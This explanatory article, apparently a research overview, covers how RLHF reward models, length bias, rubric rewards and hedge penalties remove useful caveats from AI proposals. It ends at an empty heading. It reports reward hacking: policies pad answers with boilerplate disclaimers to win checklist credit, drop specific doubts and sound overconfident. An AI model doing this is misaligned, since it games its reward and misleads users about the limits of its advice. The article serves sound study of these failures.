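# How reward-model training on length changes which caveats AI proposals contain

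## How does a reward model shape the proposals a person reads?

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score that stands in for human judgment of the answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone marked the better of two answers, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

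Learned scores matter most where no program can check the answer. A program can test code, but it usually cannot test a proposal, meaning an answer, plan or recommendation that a person will accept, reject or choose from several, so developers still use a model of human judgment to grade it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 for a reward model aimed at hard-to-verify tasks and lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among systems with checklist-like criteria in their training, though developers only partly document much of this.

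A reward model's scores depend on an answer's length as well as its content. Many reward models give higher scores to long answers, and developers counter this with length penalties and training data that favour short ones. Both the bias and the corrections affect a proposal's caveats, the content that limits what it claims or recommends.

### One proposal in two versions

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks a model how to cut missed appointments. The clinic and the figures here are invented. Version A of the answer runs:

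> I recommend sending reminders by text message instead of phoning. Clinics that switched saw about a fifth fewer missed appointments, though that figure comes from two small studies, both in cities. Texting works only if you have a current mobile number for most patients. Phoning only the patients who have missed a visit before would cost less and may do nearly as well.

Version B runs:

> Send reminders by text message in place of phone calls. Clinics that switched saw about a fifth fewer missed appointments.

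A contains a condition (current phone numbers), a doubt about the evidence (two small urban studies) and an alternative (phoning a few patients). The manager of a rural clinic with ten-year-old contact records can see from A that the plan may fail there and that there is something else to try. Every sentence of B also appears in A, and none is false, but a manager who receives B can only accept or reject the plan. Nothing in B indicates that phone numbers or study sizes are worth asking about.

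### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. The marks don't have to come from paid labellers. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: about 19,600 examples with human labels, 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 40,000 pairs that a model produced when prompted for better and worse replies.

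To turn such marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden strength r and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these chances.

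*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the typical reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into one number, the score. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under its scores. If a labeller picked answer A over answer B and the model had scored A one point higher, the predicted probability of that choice was 73%, and the correction is small. If the model had scored A one point lower, the predicted probability was only 27%, and the correction is much larger.

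A and B differ only in the three caveats, so r(A) − r(B) measures the caveats' combined effect on the score. The formula doesn't determine whether that effect is positive or negative. The comparison also doesn't record why a labeller chose an answer. One labeller may pick A because the gap in the evidence matters and another because A looks more thorough, but both choices look the same in the data. Some projects ask for more detail. Anthropic's early work, for example, let labellers grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the reward model still trained only on which answer won. He also points out that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative the labeller saw.

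### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed without limit, the policy would wander off into text on which the scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore hold it near the model they started from. They subtract a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the policy puts weight on text that the starting model would rarely write. Most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The quantity to maximise is then

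average score − beta × KL divergence from the starting model

and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises it:

policy(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Z is practically impossible to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for A and for B. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes it:

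policy(A) / policy(B) = start(A) / start(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

Training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by a factor that depends on the score difference and on beta. Beta sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. With a high beta, the trained model writes much as it did before, while with a low beta, even a slight difference in score largely determines what it writes. If A and B score the same, their odds don't change.

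The two formulas together have a consequence that is easy to miss. Let the starting model write A and B equally often, and let B score 0.1 higher. By Bradley-Terry, labellers would then pick B 52.5% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The optimal policy looks quite different:

| beta | odds of B over A | share of A among the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
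| 0.04 | 12 to 1 | 7.6% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |

At a beta of 1, the policy reproduces the split among labellers. At lower values it exaggerates the split, because the formula raises the labellers' odds to the power 1/beta. That is the 25th power at a beta of 0.04 and the 50th at 0.02. Both betas are ordinary settings. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard weight, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used 0.02 in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

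The table describes an ideal end point, and a real run of a few hundred steps may stop well short of it. Settings are hard to compare across runs because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten, as Lamparth and colleagues stress. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The direction of the effect still carries over. A mild but steady preference against caveats in the comparisons can remove nearly all caveats from the output. Anything that shifts r(A) changes the same exponent, whether it is a bias toward long answers or a penalty on length.

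Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues proposed. This method has the same optimum, so the odds formula still applies, with the scores now implicit in the policy.

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and selects from its output. The system draws n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the reader receives the top one. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on a single query. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) considers two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The lower-scoring output is returned only if all n draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/2^n. If B outscores A, the manager sees A one time in 16 with four draws and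 one time in 256 with eight. These odds are the same whether B's score is higher by 0.001 or by five.

A real model can write far more than two answers to a prompt. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that best-of-n multiplies an answer's starting probability by n × q^(n−1), where q is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With 16 draws, the median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely as before, while an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as likely. Gui and colleagues group best-of-n with RLHF because both shift probability toward the starting model's higher-scoring answers. Neither method can therefore add a caveat that the starting model would never have written.

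### Useful caveats and boilerplate

The clinic example has three caveats, but there are other kinds. A condition limits a recommendation to certain circumstances. A risk is a harm the plan could do even where it works, such as relatives reading a patient's reminders on a shared phone. A gap in the evidence is something researchers have measured little or not at all, such as the effect of text reminders outside cities. A degree of doubt is the level of confidence in a claim, such as a two-in-three chance that the saving will appear. A rival option is something else the reader could do instead.

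Writers often express doubt with a hedge, such as "I am not sure, but". They can also hedge a claim that nobody disputes, or convey real doubt without a hedge, as in "The figure comes from two small studies".

A caveat is useful if it could change what the reader does. A manager who learns that the plan depends on current mobile numbers can check the records before spending anything. The manager learns nothing about text reminders from boilerplate such as "results may vary, so consult a professional", which could be added to any proposal. Many sentences fall in between. Lambert prints a sample answer on sleeping better that ends by suggesting a clinician for persistent or severe problems. For some readers that is the most important line in the answer, though it would fit most health advice equally well.

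RLHF can produce too many empty caveats. Lambert lists stock phrases ("As an AI language model..."), uninformative hedging and constant apology among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, where training kept raising the score after answers had stopped improving. He also warns that preference data can overweight confidence at the expense of appropriate uncertainty. Both problems can occur together because the exponent in the odds formula works in either direction. A slight preference for cautious-sounding answers could spread a stock disclaimer across nearly everything the policy writes, while a slight preference against specific doubts removes the sentence about two small studies. Counting hedges would not reveal that removal, and the count might even rise.

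### Caveats nobody wrote and caveats in discarded drafts

Reinforcement learning can leave a caveat out of a proposal by changing what the policy writes. In the table, the policy writes a draft like A about once in 13 tries at a beta of 0.04, and about once in 150 at 0.02. A manager who asks once will almost certainly get B, and there will be no discarded copy of A.

With best-of-n on an unchanged model, the policy still writes A as often as before, but selection drops it. As an example of the scale, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when researchers used a learned scoring model and computing equal to 256 independent samples. (The deployed product did not include the technique at the time.) Rejected drafts matter little on a question with one right answer, but on a proposal, one of them may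 hold the only mention of the rival option. Because those drafts were written, anyone who kept them could search them for caveats that the winner lacks.

Developers can also turn the second situation into the first. In rejection sampling, they draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and train the model further on only the highest-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues devised a way to train a model to imitate best-of-n directly, which avoids drawing n answers each time. To the extent that such training succeeds, the model stops producing the drafts that selection would have discarded, so there are no rejected drafts left to search.

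The manager can judge the proposals only by their text, and training has already influenced what that text includes. Asking for more proposals is of limited help. If three independent draws each have a 7.6% chance of including the caveats, there is a 79% chance that none of them does. In that case, the manager compares three plans with no stated limits, and may pick a different one than they would have after reading the caveats.

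That pick may become training data. Chat products sometimes show a user two answers and record the preferred one, and Lambert says it is important to collect comparisons of answers from the model family being trained. When both answers resemble B, the comparison provides no information about how much the reader would have valued A's caveats. The reward model's score for those caveats then depends on older comparisons, collected when the policy still wrote such caveats.

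## Why do reward models favour longer answers, and what fills the extra length?

Version A of the clinic proposal has 63 words and version B has 20. A reward model that favours long answers will tend to score A higher, so A's caveats could survive training even if no labeller cared about them. How well the preference for length protects caveats depends on why it exists and on what else a policy can write to make an answer longer.

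### Longer summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered the bias while training models to summarise Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They expected length to complicate their comparisons, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. Labellers preferred the largest model's summaries to the human ones, and correcting for length lowered that preference by about 5%, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

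A separate test compared the reward model's preferences with people's. Labellers improved existing summaries with the smallest edits they could, and other people then compared the two versions. The people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the people's rate fell to 76.4% and the reward model's fell much further, to 62.6%.

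The labellers had understandable reasons for preferring longer summaries. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of weight, and conciseness came fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose. On news articles, they rated the first three sentences of the article (475 characters on average) at 6.23 out of 7 and the publisher's own summary (314 characters) at 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at the shorter length, so that length accounted for most of the gap. They then read 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the longer version, and in 13 of them the shorter summary had left out a key point of the article.

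Labellers sometimes preferred coverage to accuracy. In one hard case that the researchers picked by hand, four of seven chose a broader summary with an inaccurate claim over a narrower, entirely accurate one.

The preference for longer answers also depends on what labellers are asked to judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) told labellers to choose the summary that made better use of its own length, whether that was 100 tokens or 200. With that instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. Most comparisons of chat answers come with no such instruction, so a labeller can reward the longer answer for covering more.

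### How much of the improvement is length?

By 2023, many groups had reported that answers grew longer during RLHF. Singhal and colleagues used the three datasets described earlier to measure how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of length with score | Mean tokens before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with human labels | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
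| Technical answers ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| Dialogue with model-made preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The correlation is between length and score across eight answers to the same prompt. A value of 1 means that score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 means no linear relation. The dataset with the weakest preference for length produced the reward model with the strongest correlation, so the imbalance in the labels can't fully explain the correlation.

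Singhal and colleagues found a likely cause by tracking each training pair through several rounds of reward-model training. On most pairs, the model never became confident about which answer was better. Where it was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and where it was confidently wrong, it was usually the shorter one. Length is much easier to learn from a small, noisy set of comparisons than a labeller's reason for valuing the sentence about two small studies.

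*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exaggeration in newer models. In its test set of dialogues, labellers preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B matched the labellers' choice in 81% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 57% where they preferred the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second slightly below chance. These accuracies imply that the two models scored the longer answer higher in roughly 65% and 69% of all pairs, compared with the labellers' 58%.

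Policies trained with these reward models then raised their scores partly by writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length and measured how much scores rose within each group. With length held fixed in this way, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained on the human-labelled questions, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on the technical answers, where the policy was already close to its maximum length. The rest of the gain came from writing longer answers.

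Their most striking experiment removed the reward model altogether. They replaced it with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

which gives the highest reward to an answer of exactly the target length, whatever it contains. The targets were 156, 200 and 120 tokens for the three datasets, in the order of the table. A panel of language models that simulated human annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Ordinary training with a learned reward model had achieved 58%, 58% and 63%. When the panel compared the two kinds of trained policy directly, the length-only policy won 48%, 43% and 48% of the time.

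The simulated annotators may share the bias toward long text, but that would explain only part of the result. On the human-labelled questions, the longest of eight drafts from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary drafts. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so something besides length had improved. Singhal and colleagues note that answers of the right length are often more informative. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and public datasets, and they caution that large commercial systems may behave differently.

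### From a small preference to nearly all long answers

The odds formula from the previous section applies to length as well. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two answers 57% of the time, and a reward model learns this and nothing else. By Bradley-Terry, the score gap between a long and a short answer is

ln(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28

If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, training with a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.28 / 0.1), or about 17, so the optimal policy writes long answers about 94% of the time. At a beta of 0.04, the odds exceed 1,000 to 1. With the preferences that Singhal and colleagues measured, a beta of 0.1 gives long answers 91%, 98% and 99.5% of the time.

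Real reward models also respond to content, and the bonus for length doesn't grow indefinitely. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to their reward model's scores, the score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes falling slightly for the longest answers. Their dialogues were short, though, and the score may level off at a different length on other data.

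Answers in current systems grow far beyond 100 tokens. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the chat versions of two Qwen3 models against a recent open reward model. They compared GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those scoring above the group's average, with a version that rescales the reward by length, and tested the resulting models on two chat benchmarks.

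| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

The rescaling multiplies each reward by 1 / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length of the group). An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. With this change, the larger model improved slightly more on Arena-Hard-Auto than it did under ordinary training, while its answers stayed almost the same length as before training. So the improvement didn't require the roughly 1,170 extra tokens per answer that ordinary training added. After ordinary training, the smaller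 model's answers were nearly three times as long, but it did worse on AlpacaEval than before.

These results suggest that long answers don't have to be so long, but they don't show what the extra tokens contained. A benchmark score doesn't measure how many conditions or doubts an answer contains, so a 1,178-token answer could have kept the useful caveats of a 2,343-token one or dropped them all.

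Reward models that write out a judgment before giving a score can also prefer longer outputs to better concise ones when they grade long chains of reasoning. Varied training data and deliberately tricky examples often fail to prevent this, because a policy in training can still find long outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Useful detail and filler

Consider a third version of the clinic proposal, also invented. Version C runs:

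> Send reminders by text message instead of phone calls. Clinics that switched saw about a fifth fewer missed appointments. Text messages are quick to send and easy to read, and patients can check them at any time of day. Staff spend less time on the phone and more time with patients. Results may vary, so consult a professional before making any changes.

C and A each have 63 words, so a reward that depended only on length would score them equally, even though C has none of A's three caveats and ends with a boilerplate sentence.

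Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Loose lips sink ships* that reward models have a length bias, mistakenly predicting that people prefer longer responses, and that the resulting outputs are longer without a matching increase in helpful information.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes a serious opposing case that length is mostly a surface sign of something worth rewarding. The paper divides the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper estimates with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question. Longer answers usually have more information mass, so a judge who values information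 will often choose them.

In one test, GPT-4 answered 805 instructions in several styles and then judged those answers against its normal ones. Answers that repeated the normal text three times lost more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat normal ones and normal answers beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70%.

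So this judge didn't reward length indiscriminately. A's three caveats contain information that is hard to guess from the question, while C's remarks about quick, readable messages are predictable, so a judge that rewards information mass should score A higher. But conditional entropy measures how surprising a text is, and a surprising detail can be useless to the reader. The judge was also a general-purpose language model following a prompt, and a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons may have learned much cruder rules.

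Hu and colleagues also report evidence of a preference for length itself. Among answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an analysis of several hundred words, while a human preferred a short answer. Training on preferences improved models' win rates, but the gain was smaller when each answer was compared with a reference answer of similar length, so only part of the measured improvement came from the extra text.

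### Rewards for including things

With a rubric reward, we can see what kind of content earns credit. For each prompt, a grader model marks each item on a checklist of weighted criteria as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions.

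A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check for each one. The table gives the results for a medical run with a strong grader.

| What the criterion checks | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
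| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Factual correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first five rows reward an answer for containing something, and together they make up 90.2% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues say this imbalance arises because someone writing a checklist can list the facts and disclaimers a good answer should include, but can't list all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble.

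The policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three strong language models then rated the old and new answers on seven-point scales without seeing the checklists. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The same judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the checklists, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they could not.

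Disclaimers increased more than anything else in the table, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. If the added disclaimers had contained useful caveats, the rating should have risen, because its instructions mentioned missing caveats in the middle of the scale and appropriate caveats at the top. However, the rating also covers harmful advice, and the answers contained more false claims than before, so new errors could have hidden some benefit from better caveats. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model met 56% of the disclaimer criteria after training, up from 45%, while its safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14.

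The typical disclaimer criterion helps explain why. In one example, an answer earns credit if it tells the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can learn one sentence that meets this criterion on almost every medical question. On a similar checklist for the clinic, C's last sentence would probably earn the credit, and none of A's three caveats would.

Checklists can also reward specific caveats. One HealthBench criterion requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions. This is a real limit on a diagnosis, and Mahmoud and colleagues classify it as factual content rather than as a disclaimer. The caveat earns credit because someone wrote a criterion for it. A criterion writer who didn't know that the studies of text reminders were done in cities couldn't have written the matching criterion for the clinic.

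A grader can misapply even a well-written criterion. Across four training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and all three stronger judges refused it. In 16.6% of them, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a rationale, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required. A stronger grader made about one seventh as many mistakes, but nearly the same share were of this kind. If a grader accepts "text reminders reduce missed appointments" when the criterion also requires "in the urban clinics studied", the policy gains nothing by adding the qualifier.

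Mahmoud and colleagues show that the trained model met more of the content criteria while its answers became longer and less accurate. They are cautious about the cause, since they didn't change the weights to see whether the decline would stop. They also trained each configuration only once. Rubric rewards differ from reward models trained on comparisons, so the study's percentages can't be applied to those models. But the incentive is similar wherever added content raises the reward more reliably than a mistake lowers it.

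### Writing more when unsure

Some extra text appears because the model is uncertain of the answer. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) calls this verbosity compensation. The paper tested 14 language models on five datasets and sorted the unnecessary text into five types. Every model produced such text frequently, and its presence was closely connected with uncertainty.

A long answer is therefore not necessarily a candid one. A model with weak evidence about text reminders could write "that figure comes from two small studies", which would help the manager. It could instead write C, which replaces that caveat with two sentences on the convenience of text messages. C's extra length would come from the model's uncertainty, but the manager couldn't infer this, because a confident model may also write at length.

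A reward for length makes it harder for a model to unlearn the habit of writing at length when it is unsure, because three paragraphs earn more of that reward than a short answer that briefly states the doubt. Stating the doubt may also raise or lower the score, depending on how the reward model scores hedges.

### How far length protects a caveat

We can estimate the protection using the three versions of the clinic proposal. Suppose the starting model writes A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. Suppose also that the reward model gives both A and C the 0.28 length bonus from the earlier example, and that beta is 0.1. The outcome then depends on how the reward model scores A's caveats relative to C's filler.

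| | Share of A | Share of C | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| After training, A and C score the same | 18.9% | 75.5% | 5.6% |
| After training, A scores 0.1 more than C | 38.7% | 57.0% | 4.3% |
| After training, C scores 0.1 more than A | 8.2% | 89.3% | 2.5% |

If A and C score the same, the preference for length displaces B and nearly doubles the share of proposals with useful caveats, but C's share grows by the same factor. If C scores just 0.1 higher than A, a gap at which labellers would be almost evenly split between the two, A ends up rarer than before training.

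The evidence is mixed on whether A or C would score higher. The judge that Hu and colleagues tested gave lower scores to irrelevant padding and higher scores to information, which favours A. Stock disclaimers reliably earned credit on the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which favours C. Neither experiment compared specific caveats with filler of the same length, a comparison that would settle the question for a given reward model.

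A long answer can also contain both. The clause "though that figure comes from two small studies, both in cities" has 63 characters. It would take up 3% of a 2,086-character answer, the average length before training in the medical experiment, and about 1% of a 5,778-character answer, the average after training. The judges' conciseness rating in that experiment fell from 5.71 to 2.80, on a scale where the lowest score means useful information is buried in noise.

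A stock disclaimer may do more harm here than ordinary padding because readers can mistake it for the answer's real caveats. A manager who reads "results may vary, so consult a professional" at the end of a long proposal could reasonably conclude that there was nothing more specific to worry about, and never go back to find the eleven words about the studies.

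## How do reward models score an admission of uncertainty?

A caveat affects an answer's score in two ways. It adds words, and a reward model may favour or penalise extra words whatever they contain. It also tells the reader something, such as how weak the evidence is, and this can raise or lower the score separately:

r(proposal with caveat) − r(proposal without it) = price of the words + price of the meaning

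A caveat can change an answer's score through its length and its meaning. The effect of length is the change in score from adding a neutral clause of the same length instead, and the rest of the caveat's effect is due to its meaning. If the meaning lowers the score by more than the added length raises it, the caveat lowers the score even when the reward model favours long answers.

### The same answer with a different confidence

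Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, varied the confidence stated in an answer while barely changing its length. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs better answers with worse ones, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each. The number was random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and the prompt explained the scale. They then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the number.

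Leng and colleagues' main test covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities imply a score. Both consistently scored an answer higher with a high confidence number attached than with a low one. That is defensible for the better answers, but it also happened with the worse ones, where low confidence would have served a reader better. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the worse answer got the higher score substantially more often than when neither had a number.

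Preference datasets rarely contain answers with explicit confidence scores for labellers to compare, so the two models probably learned this indirectly from some other feature of the comparisons, such as confident wording.

### A hedge in front of a quiz answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared how five reward models score a plain answer ("The answer is...") and one that expresses doubt in words ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Three of the models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The others are AllenAI-Llama-8B, also near the top, and a much weaker 2023 model built on DeBERTa. The test used about 27,300 questions from four multiple-choice datasets: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with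 believable wrong options) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the possible answers in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

A hedge may prevent a mistake if the answer is wrong, but makes the reader check needlessly if it is correct. The next table gives the share of cases in which a wrong answer scored higher with a hedge than without one. An ideal ranking would never place the hedged wrong answer lower.

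| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

In 19 of the 20 cells, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged version. Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-ranked of the five models, scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% to 10.0% of cases.

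Fein and colleagues also compared hedged correct answers with unhedged wrong ones. The last column of the next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, on average, when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
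| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. In 15 of the 20 cells, a plain wrong answer beat a hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa had the smallest fall, at 9.4 points, but adding those points back to its average gives only about 50%, which is no better than chance.

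On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when its ranking was right and 98.6% of the time when its ranking was wrong. A preference for plain wording could be reasonable when the model can identify the right answer, but that wouldn't explain the preference on questions it ranked wrongly.

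On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It preferred the plain correct answer in 84.6% of cases when its own ranking was right, but in only 23.5% when that ranking was wrong. This is close to what a reader would want, so a reward model can learn to reward doubt where it is warranted. But the same model favoured the hedged wrong answer only 5.6% of the time in mathematics, so this behaviour doesn't carry over to every kind of question.

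Fein and colleagues also appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer. For each reward model, they measured the rank correlation between the confidence level it scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation of the five models, at 0.35, and DeBERTa's was zero. Skywork-Llama-8B therefore responds somewhat sensibly to a confidence label, though it almost always gives a lower score to a hedge in a sentence.

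The hedge adds seven words, and length could account for part of the penalty, because the four newer models in the same study scored wordy answers lower. DeBERTa scored wordy answers higher but still usually scored the hedged ones lower, so its penalty must come from something other than length. Leng and colleagues' confidence scores barely change the length, so their results also suggest that meaning affects the reward.

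### What labellers contributed

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this penalty. Among models from 2023, they found that base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. They then searched four preference datasets for both kinds of language. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. Labellers therefore didn't favour confident language, but they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

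That preference is small, but training can amplify it. If the 9% means labellers picked the plain text 54.5% of the time, a policy that starts out writing both equally often would end up favouring plain text 6 to 1 at a beta of 0.1, and 91 to 1 at 0.04, according to the odds formula from the first section.

The labellers may have rejected hedged texts more often because of errors rather than doubt, since models tend to hedge when they are wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on exam questions, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of answers that expressed certainty. A reward model trained on the labellers' choices could still learn to penalise the hedge itself, because a phrase like "I'm not sure" is easier to detect than a mistake.

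Zhou and colleagues tested the DeBERTa model too, since its training data included the four datasets. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Taken literally, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that labellers would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did. However, the test used fragments with no answer after them, such as "I think it's", and scores on such odd text may mean little. On Fein and colleagues' complete answers, DeBERTa, which first drew attention to the problem, had the mildest preference for plain wording overall, and the newer models generally penalise hedges more.

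Readers treat a plain statement much like a confident one. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to play a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Players saw only the opening words of each AI answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and nearly as often when it was plain. When it was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A reward that removes hedges therefore changes how readers interpret the answer.

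### Does the policy become more confident?

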